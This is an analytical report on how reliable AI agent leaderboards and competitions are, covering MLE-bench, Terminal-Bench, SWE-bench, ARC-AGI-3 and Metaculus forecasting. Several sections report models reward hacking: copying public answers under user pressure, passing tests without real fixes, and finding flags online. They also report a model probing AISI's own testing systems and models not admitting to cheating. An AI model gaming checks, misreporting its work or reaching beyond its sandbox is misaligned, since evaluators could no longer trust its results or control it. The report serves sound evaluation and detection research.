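The hidden test on MLE-bench protects against inflated scores only if agents don't use it while searching for a solution. Entrants can run the official grader themselves, and in 2026 this led to a public dispute. The benchmark's maintainers moved two entries to a separate list because they had used test results to guide their search. A critic then read the published code of the other entries and alleged that at least two on the main list had done the same.

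According to the critic, the top entry's code graded every candidate on the test data and favoured those with higher scores and better medals. Its developers had said that their feedback came only from separate validation data. Published code may differ from the version that produced a leaderboard result, so the allegation is not proven. The other entry's developers had disclosed that a run stopped as soon as the grader reported a medal.

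Stopping at the first medal can greatly increase an agent's chance of success. If each candidate has an independent 20% chance of earning a medal, an agent that submits one at random has a 20% chance, while an agent that can check up to five against the test and stop at the first success has a 67% chance.

Nobody had measured how much test feedback added to the disputed entries' scores. As a rough guide, using test scores only for the final choice added 9 to 13 points in the experiment by Toledo and others. The top five entries on the main list were within about three points of one another, so even a much smaller advantage could have changed their order.

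The rule was also hard to enforce. Only 15 of the 28 entries on the main list had published all their code. One of the two entries that the maintainers moved had no public code, and its developers had reported the practice themselves, so a team could keep its place by disclosing nothing. The critic proposed a single list with columns showing each entry's hardware, outside knowledge and use of test scores. Teams would then no longer be moved for being honest, although readers would still have to trust what they disclosed.

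### Scaffold optimisers on Terminal-Bench

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of tuning. The researchers compared three programs that use a language model to improve an agent's scaffold. All three started from the same agent, which ran GPT-5.5, and tuned it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each could run the agent 200 times, or about 17 times per task. The researchers then tested the tuned agents on ten more hard tasks.

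| Scaffold | Success on the 12 old tasks | Success on the 10 new tasks | Lost gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 50% | – |
| Tuned by GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 23 |
| Tuned by Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | −16 |
| Tuned by RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 2 |

Wang and colleagues report only RELAI-VCL's figure for the new tasks separately, but the other figures can be calculated from the totals for all 22 tasks.

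GEPA made the agent better at the tasks used to tune it but worse at new ones. GEPA would have ranked above Meta Harness on a leaderboard based on the tuning tasks, but on the new tasks Meta Harness came first and GEPA last.

The samples are too small to establish this by themselves. GEPA's agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on the new tasks (two per task), while the untuned agent succeeded in 10. That difference could easily be chance. Meta Harness's negative lost gain is another sign of noise, because it would mean that tuning helped more on tasks the optimiser had never seen. The new tasks also had a longer time limit, which some scaffolds may have used better than others.

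The changes to the scaffolds are more convincing evidence. GEPA could edit only the prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 and included named lessons about individual tasks. Meta Harness edited the code so that the agent could tell more reliably when a command had finished, and could recover from badly formed tool calls. RELAI-VCL added a step that sorted tasks by type and a set of checks before the agent declared a task complete. It also rejected any change that broke a task the agent could already solve. The changes made by Meta Harness and RELAI-VCL should help on many tasks, but GEPA's lessons about individual tasks are unlikely to help on others.

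In a second round, each optimiser could tune its agent on all 22 tasks. GEPA's agent improved from 54.5% to 72.7% on the full set, and its prompt grew to 195 lines. RELAI-VCL's agent improved from 72.7% to 77.3%, while Meta Harness's fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. There was no third batch of tasks, so these results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, which developed RELAI-VCL, so another team should repeat the comparison with more tasks. The same design would suit a competition, because an organiser who keeps the untuned starting agent and a second batch of tasks can calculate how much of each entry's gain is lost on the second batch.

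### Pressure to raise a public score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau et al., 2026) introduced AgentPressureBench, a benchmark built from 34 Kaggle datasets. Each coding agent had to improve a machine-learning program over up to 30 rounds. It could see the answers to a public evaluation set, but a private set stayed hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

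In a small pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five attempts at predicting a yes-or-no label in census data. The agents used the public answers, and all ten runs ended with a public score of 100%, but accuracy on the private set averaged about 81%.

The full benchmark covered 13 models and 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues found that agents exploited the public answers in 403 of those runs, including at least one on every dataset. An AI judge decided which runs involved exploitation, and a comparison with human reviewers suggests that it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. Stronger models exploited the answers more often, and GPT-5.4 did so in 97% of its runs.

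Agents copied the answers in 53% of the offending rounds and trained a model on them in 47%, with both happening in some rounds. Only about 10% involved using the answers to choose a model's settings, which is closer to what teams do on an ordinary leaderboard. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about reward hacking than about overfitting, although the two can be hard to separate when an agent does the tuning for a human team.

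The researchers also varied the user's tone, using four models and three of the datasets. Each row below covers 12 runs. The last column shows hidden performance ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Rank on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 25% | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 58% | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Insistent | 75% | 4.1 | 0.33 |
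| Abusive | 42% | 12.2 | 0.31 |

Firmer demands led to earlier exploitation and worse hidden results, though agents began exploiting later under abuse than under insistence. The researchers do not report how many points the gap between public and private scores grew. Hidden rank may have fallen partly because a run ended once the public score was perfect, which left an agent that copied the answers early with less time to build a good model.

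When the prompt told agents not to use the public answers for training, tuning or prediction, the number of runs in which they exploited those answers fell from all 12 to one. Describing the data as a held-out test reduced it only to nine. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% in public and 97% in private when it copied the answers. With the instruction, it scored 97% on both, so copying had raised only its public score. On another dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers and scored 100% in public but zero in private.

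A contest organiser could easily add such an instruction to the rules. It would be safer to keep the answers away from the agents as well, since one run in 12 still broke the rule.

### ARC-AGI-3: public and hidden games

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles used in ARC Prize 2025, shows that a gap between public and hidden scores is hard to interpret. Each task is a small video game without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, then apply them to harder levels. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at the launch in March 2026, people scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

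*Schema* (2026) describes three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games for its own tests of commercial models and another 55, fully private, for the contest. If a game has L levels, an agent's score on it is

**( sum over completed levels of l × min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) ) / (1 + 2 + … + L)**

Here l is the level's number, hₗ the number of actions in the human baseline and aₗ the number the agent took. The score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so speed on one level can't make up for failure on another. An agent that completes the first three of five levels at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on each of those levels, it scores 10%.

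*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, describes the public games as a demonstration. ARC Prize made them accessible to human players and kept some of the private games' mechanics out of them so that developers could not prepare for those mechanics. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, the benchmark holds out whole tasks, as it should to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar games. But this means that even an untuned agent should do worse on the hidden games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the paper's scaffold, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

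With their scaffold, Schema, the same model scored 95.35% on the public games. In Schema, the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. A version using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%. These scores are partly the result of selection, because the team took games that scored below 80, reran them with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. A month later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO scaffold had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, presumably also on the public games, since outside developers do not have the hidden ones.

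Such scores may not reflect mastery of the whole benchmark. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that simple tricks, such as repeating one action, can win all 25 public games. These wins may take many actions and so score badly, but they show that the games do not always require the exploration they are meant to test. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes other near-perfect results as saturation of the public set only. The models in that study were released after the games, so the games may have been in their training data. The researchers hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

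Schema added 82 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, but it is unknown how much of that gain would remain on the hidden games, because there is no score for the model with Schema on them. The model's scores without Schema are little help in estimating it. If the score with Schema fell by the same proportion as the score without it, it would be about 56% on the hidden games. If it fell by the same number of points, it would be about 90%. ARC Prize could measure the score by running Schema with GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games.

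### Which scaffolds should count?

Besides overfitting, the dispute over scaffolds is about whether they understate a model's ability. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official scaffold had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. Sol's score tripled with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long record instead of losing it. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold.

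ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from two scaffolds. With the Standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's records, according to EconoTimes (2026). Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter by December.

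Someone comparing models might prefer the Standard scaffold, because it gives every model the same simple form of memory. The higher score is more relevant for estimating a capability ceiling, as long as it comes from games the developers have not tuned on. The Provider Adapter's features are useful for any long task and contain no advice about games, so the extra 37 points are unlikely to come from overfitting to particular games. Hidden games protect against inflated scores but don't correct for a weak scaffold, so even a careful test on them without the adapter would have understated Astra's ability by at least 37 points.

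Schema is harder to classify because writing and testing a program is a general method, but one that suits games with consistent rules better than most real work. Schema's score on hidden games would show whether it works on other games of this type, but not whether it would help an agent do anything else.

### The ARC-AGI-3 contest

ARC Prize tried out the format in 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that eight of the 12 entries ran on the hidden games, and that the best, from a team at Tufa Labs, scored 12.58%. The organisers also found that brute force could beat some of the preview games, so a high score on those would have been weak evidence of an agent's reasoning.

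The full 2026 contest gives some evidence that results on public games are a poor guide to results on hidden ones. In ARC Prize's account of the best entries up to 30 June, the third-place developer said that tests on the public games had not reliably predicted the leaderboard score. That developer had built a system to generate several possible actions and choose between them, but the best run did not use it. Tufa Labs, in first place, found that hand-built tools made its agent worse and that a simple scaffold worked better. These reports come from individual teams running small open models, and none includes a full set of public and hidden scores.

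Tufa Labs won the contest with a score of 72.56% in results published on 4 December. Its developers had worked on ARC-AGI-3 for more than a year, including the preview. They could not inspect the private games, so the result shows that long work on one benchmark can produce an agent that handles unfamiliar tasks of the same kind.

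## How much of an agent leaderboard is cheating, leaked answers or faulty grading?

People often call an agent overfitted when its score falls on new tasks. The cause may be tuning that does not transfer, but people also use the word for four other faults.

| Fault | Who causes it | Would a hidden test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold contains answers | The entrant, on purpose or by accident | Yes, since the answers are to other tasks |
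| The model finds a loophole during the test | The model, using a gap the organisers left | Only if the hidden tasks lack the same gap |
| Contamination: the answers were in the training data | The model's developer | Yes, if the hidden tasks are new and unpublished |
| Wrong grading | The organisers | Not if they grade the hidden tasks in the same way |

There is no single figure for how common these faults are. Investigators have found successful cheating in anywhere from 0.1% of runs to 73% of solved tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the method of counting.

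### Answers in the scaffold

A 2026 audit by DebugML found cheating in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks, including the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2 at the time.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have named several agents on their leaderboard that had access to solutions or tests. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 contained encrypted solutions. The maintainers removed it, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent Pilot came with a copy of each task's tests, which the company said it had included by accident when reusing old code. The maintainers removed that entry too but invited QuantFlow to resubmit. A third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it put a solution from the internet into that file. The maintainers set the scores for those runs to zero.

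The new rules penalize cheating by the model and by the entrant differently. If a model exploits a loophole, the run scores zero. If the entrant alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, the whole submission is removed. Entrants must now supply logs of every successful run, which an AI judge checks for reward hacking, and they can dispute its findings. The maintainers also rely on the community to spot cheating by entrants, which may be harder to see in a log because an agent with hidden answers could pretend to work through a task. Other rankings have adopted similar penalties. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index began giving zero to Terminal-Bench attempts with reward hacking in August 2026.

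Solutions can be valid even when a submission breaks the rules. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an earlier OB-1 submission that allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most had a limit of five. The maintainers accepted that this was a misunderstanding, and OB-1 came first again when OpenBlock resubmitted it with the correct limits. The extra time was unfair to other entrants, but any tasks the agent really solved would still show what it could do in 30 minutes.

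Evaluators can also unknowingly use a scaffold that contains answers. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold from the official code of τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks. Its prompt included worked examples, some of which were tasks from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only when they analysed the logs, after paying for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold from their results.

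### Loopholes that models find

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched its old test logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report how often agents succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (CTF challenges) | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Consulted later versions of the software | 0.1% |
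| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the target instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, because CAISI's search tool may have missed some cases. Most of them also rest on very few runs. On Cybench, for example, CAISI found three successful cases by GPT-5 and one by the older model o3. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right. The low rates on most of the benchmarks are therefore due more to the difficulty of cheating than to models not trying.

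The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, that every model tried to cheat in some of the cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. By contrast, NIST cites a study with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more.

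The highest rates come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public software-engineering tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to examine 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. It counted a run as reward hacking only if the log showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro: tasks with reward hacking | Terminal-Bench 2.1: tasks with reward hacking |
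|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Most of the violations involved unintended access to the reference solution. The percentages are higher than CAISI's partly because Luo and colleagues left out failed runs, generally compared only tasks that every model being compared had passed, and counted a task if any successful attempt involved reward hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores show how much the results depend on the benchmark.

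Luo and colleagues do not credit the newest models with better behaviour. The models did not all have the same access to the internet or to the software's history, so some may have been unable to take the shortcut. The choice of tasks explains little of the fall, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

A benchmark can also have serious weaknesses that no entrant has used. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley study, describes a program that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows the benchmarks were vulnerable, not that any ranked entry had exploited them. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers found that all four of their agent benchmarks were open to some cheating. They fixed the leaks they could and checked their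 own runs, but found no significant reward hacking.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 software repairs and keep 500 that seemed fair. Companies widely used it to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

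OpenAI's first reason was that the tests rejected correct work. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as the name of a function that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not specify. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

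That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If an agent without inside knowledge could pass none of them, its maximum score would be about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so the flawed tasks may partly explain the slow progress OpenAI had noticed near the top. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so it doesn't show how common such flaws were in the rest.

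The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found evidence of leakage for more than 65% of the tasks in every model it tested. For more than 18%, the models could reproduce part of the actual repair or its tests. Neither study shows how many points this added to a score, since a model that has memorized a repair might also have been able to work it out.

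Leaked answers and faulty tests made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required an option that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the software's later release notes. A flawed test may reject a good programmer's work but pass a model that has memorized the answer. New hidden tasks would remove the advantage of memorization, but such tests would still reject correct work.

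Bad tests can also accept wrong work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that weak tests had put 24% of the top 50 places on SWE-bench Verified in the wrong order. The paper also found that an agent that did nothing would succeed on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the grader treated an empty answer as a correct refusal.

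OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, the main problem was a test that required something the instructions left out, which would make scores too low. The main problem was weak tests in another 34 and instructions that gave away part of the solution or the tests in 22, both of which would make scores too high. Most of the rest had faults in the grading software or the computing environment.

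Even this repair, which took engineers 404 hours, left some faults in the grading. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a Claude model attack 100 of the revised tasks, and for 23 of them the model produced a wrong solution that passed.

### Repairs that raised scores

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had since changed, and eight did not allow enough time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a query in one database language, but its tests expected another.

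Agents scored up to 12 points higher on the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gaining the most. The order of the 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The old leaderboard was therefore reliable enough for choosing between agents, at least when their scores differed widely, but not for judging whether an agent had reached a dangerous level, because the error in the best scores might have been larger than their distance to the threshold.

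The tasks that nobody had solved are even more relevant to a capability ceiling. After the repairs, every task in the benchmark had been solved by at least one agent. Before the repairs, an observer might have taken the unsolved tasks as evidence of what the models could not do. Faulty grading on CORE-Bench had hidden ability in the same way.

Time limits can also hide an agent's ability, even when the task itself works properly. Buchanan and colleagues found that Terminus 2 scored up to 29.9 points below Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when both used the same OpenAI model. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus 2, a simple scaffold, had mostly been slower. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and the leading models rarely run out of time. That version also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two whose solutions were public.

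### How an invalid solution removes the lower bound

A solution cannot count towards the lower bound if the agent copied it or if it passed only because of a grading error. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find from the logs that 20 of those passes were invalid, the supported lower bound is 40 tasks. The model might have been able to solve some of the other 20 properly, but the contest has not shown it.

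Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. The logs revealed the copying but not how many of those tasks the model could solve without it, so researchers blocked the website it had copied from. The model still solved 237 of them. Counting the other 114 as successes would have added about 16 points to its score, while excluding all 351 would have left out the 237 it could solve without the website.

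Even a low rate of cheating can make the winning score misleading. Suppose that five of 100 teams cheat and each gains 15 points. The average score is then only 0.75 points too high, but if the honest teams have similar scores, the cheating teams will take the top five places. Ranking teams by score selects for inflated scores, just as it selects for good luck. Someone therefore has to read the winner's logs before using its score, even when most entries are honest.

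Asking the model whether it had cheated would take much less work, but AISI found this unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore has people review the logs for all the capability results it publishes. Reviewers can disagree, however. Two members of Luo's team independently judged whether the agent had earned its success in each of 39 successful runs, and they agreed on 34.

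Closing the loophole that appears in a log may not be enough either. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, the first fix blocked the route an agent had used but left another copy of the protected material accessible. An agent found that copy in one of seven new attempts.

### Is finding a loophole a capability?

A model clever enough to fool a grader has arguably shown a worrying ability, so a safety evaluator should not simply give it zero. AISI once set a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no harm, but AISI probably learned more about the model's risks from it than it would have from a correct answer.

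But an agent that exploits a loophole often shows a different ability from the one the task was meant to measure. An agent that finds a published flag shows that it can search the web, not that it can break into a system whose weaknesses nobody has described. How much this matters for a safety decision depends on whether the same method would work in the situation the decision is about. An agent that looks up published information about a known flaw may be behaving realistically, since real attackers can do the same, but real attackers will not find a file of correct answers next to the system they are attacking.

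CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that full internet access may sometimes be the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do, though it also makes cheating easier. As a compromise, CAISI runs coding tests offline but lets agents install software and visit approved websites in cybersecurity tests.

How an evaluator scores the loopholes can matter more than anything else in the test. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

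| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

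Counting cheating as failure gives a sound lower bound, because it credits the model only with work it has done, but it doesn't show what the model is unable to do. When a model takes a shortcut on a long task, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have finished the task honestly, so 11.3 hours can't be taken as an upper limit on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

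## How should a competition be run if its result is to inform a safety decision?

Entrants need attempts and feedback to bring out a model's full ability, but these also let them fit their agents to the tasks. Organisers can avoid much of this problem by letting entrants practise for months on one set of tasks, then running each submitted agent once on tasks that no entrant has seen.

### New tasks, scored once

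This arrangement prevents adaptive overfitting to the final tasks. It also prevents contamination if the answers did not exist when the model's developer trained it. The main drawback is that organisers have to keep producing tasks, since each is fully reliable only once. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who worked at Kaggle, describe how its contests have managed this in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. In one, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that biologists had not yet studied in the laboratory, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. In another, mathematicians wrote new problems for the contest. The Konwinski Prize froze its entries for three months, then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime. A security contest could similarly use flaws in software released after the deadline,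 but the result might arrive after the model was on sale.

Organisers' mistakes can undermine a contest even when its tasks are new. In a Kaggle contest about detecting signals from space, the files' timestamps revealed the answers. The organisers had also inserted artificial signals using less precise numbers than the background data, which left another detectable trace. Paying someone to try to cheat before the contest opens would catch some such errors.

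Entrants may also need feedback on hidden tasks during the contest, because the practice tasks may be a poor guide to them. A separate leaderboard set can provide it. Organisers can limit overfitting to that set by allowing only a few submissions and, as in the Ladder, publishing only clear improvements. These limits also make honest teams slower to find their agents' weaknesses. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids reusing questions altogether. It runs a small contest with a $1,000 prize pool every two weeks, alongside its main tournaments, according to its *FutureEval* (2026).

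### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

ARC Prize divides its tasks by how far it has exposed them:

| Set | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice and self-reported scores |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers run the models | Official scores for commercial models and selected outside entries |
| Private | A few trusted parties | The contest on Kaggle |

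Companies must agree not to keep the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and tells companies not to expect repeated tests to help them improve a model.

An outside team that wants an official score must publish its whole solution, which must cost no more than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize's staff read the code and run it themselves on the semi-private tasks. They accept the result only if it is within 10 percentage points of the public score on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. If they find that a team has manipulated its results, they can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the team. Outside academics review the methods but not every result.

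Comparing public and semi-private scores is less informative than it looks, because the sets differ in difficulty. ARC Prize expects agents to do better on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games than on the public ones, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, run without a special scaffold, did worse on them. ARC Prize also treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of leaks, but the gap will narrow anyway as both scores approach 100%.

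Organisers could measure inflation more cleanly by randomly splitting one pool of new tasks into two hidden sets, one for the leaderboard and one only for the final. If they also ran an untuned reference agent on both sets, they could calculate how much of the winner's lead over it disappears on the second. This requires more tasks, and small sets give a very uncertain estimate.

ARC Prize's spending limit is a problem for anyone who wants to know the most a model can do. ARC Prize has evidently made exceptions, since its test of GPT-6 Astra with the Standard scaffold cost $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's near-perfect run with the Provider Adapter cost less, at $18,817, and that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off. A contest should therefore let entrants bring their own scaffolds.

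### Published logs

Logs let outsiders look for cheating and distinguish a model's failures from software faults. Readers also need the settings and the cost to interpret the logs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored how fully papers described their tests, from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four on older kinds of test. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models or gave a permanent identifier for the exact test environment. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so another reader might have scored some papers differently.

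However, publishing everything has drawbacks. Logs reveal the tasks, so organisers have to wait until after the final to publish them. They also reveal methods that commercial entrants may want to keep secret. For dangerous tasks, a log of a successful attack is a set of instructions for repeating it, so only vetted reviewers should see it.

### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments are the clearest example of a contest without leaked answers, because bots predict events that have not happened yet. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Outside developers competed for $50,000. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

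Many of the bots were Metaculus's own, which used the same simple prompt with different models. Their results show how well a model forecasts without an elaborate scaffold. The table compares the accuracy of a team of the best bots with that of a team of professionals, where zero means equally accurate, and gives examples of how Metaculus's own bots placed.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | Place of a Metaculus bot |
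|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 4th |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 6th |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 1st |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | – | 10th |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | None in the top 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | – |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest results. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

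In the early tournaments, the many developers who entered got little more out of the models than one simple prompt did. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), results then depended mostly on whether a bot used a leading model. By autumn 2025, nearly all the developers Metaculus surveyed used one, and differences between scaffolds began to matter. That season, the top five bots with scaffolds beat the simple bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of progress.

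The estimate may be too high, because the top five were probably lucky as well as good. It may also be out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the estimate was about nine months old by mid-2026, and that several people in the field thought it was too low.

Spending more money or time on a bot does not reliably make it better. In the autumn 2025 survey, developers' hours had almost no correlation with their scores, and some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. In spring 2026 the correlation was stronger, at 0.32. But Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested 33 features of the bots and their development, and none had a statistically significant link with performance after correction for the number of features tested.

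The tournaments also show that tuning on the wrong practice material can worsen performance on live questions. Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to those of the platform's human users. The new prompt beat the old one on that measure but earned fewer points per live question (2.76 compared with 4.71).

### Are competitions the gold standard?

Sculley and colleagues argue that researchers should treat AI competitions as the gold standard for evaluation. Many independent teams work on the same new problem at once, so nobody benefits from an earlier team's leaked results, and competitors quickly find any flaws in the data. This is a strong argument for trusting a winning score as a measure of what the entrants achieved. But Sculley and colleagues also claim that Kaggle contests extract nearly all the useful information from their data "within the competition's constraints".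 As evidence, they say that combining entries has produced little or no improvement on the best one, though they give no figures.

Combining entries shows whether the teams had complementary strengths, but it doesn't establish the most a model can do. If all the teams missed the same method, the combination will miss it too. It also can't reveal what a model or budget outside the rules would achieve, a limitation that Poetiq's result on ARC-AGI-2 showed.

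Combining entries may also help more in agent contests than it did on Kaggle. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, though chance could explain the difference. Adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The rules that best prevent leaks can exclude the models that matter most for a safety decision. Sculley and colleagues consider a task leaked once anyone has sent it over the internet, and recommend running entries on an isolated server. Outside teams can't run a commercial model that way, because its company won't give them the weights. Either the company has to host the isolated test, or the organisers have to accept that the tasks will leave their control during the final. The second option is reasonable if nobody can change an agent after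 the final begins and the organisers never reuse the tasks.

### More scaffolds or more tasks?

An organiser with money left over could write more tasks or pay for more scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this choice using results from 22 agent benchmarks. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a test with T tasks and S scaffolds, the formula is

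**reliability = M / ( M + A/T + B/S + C/(T × S) )**

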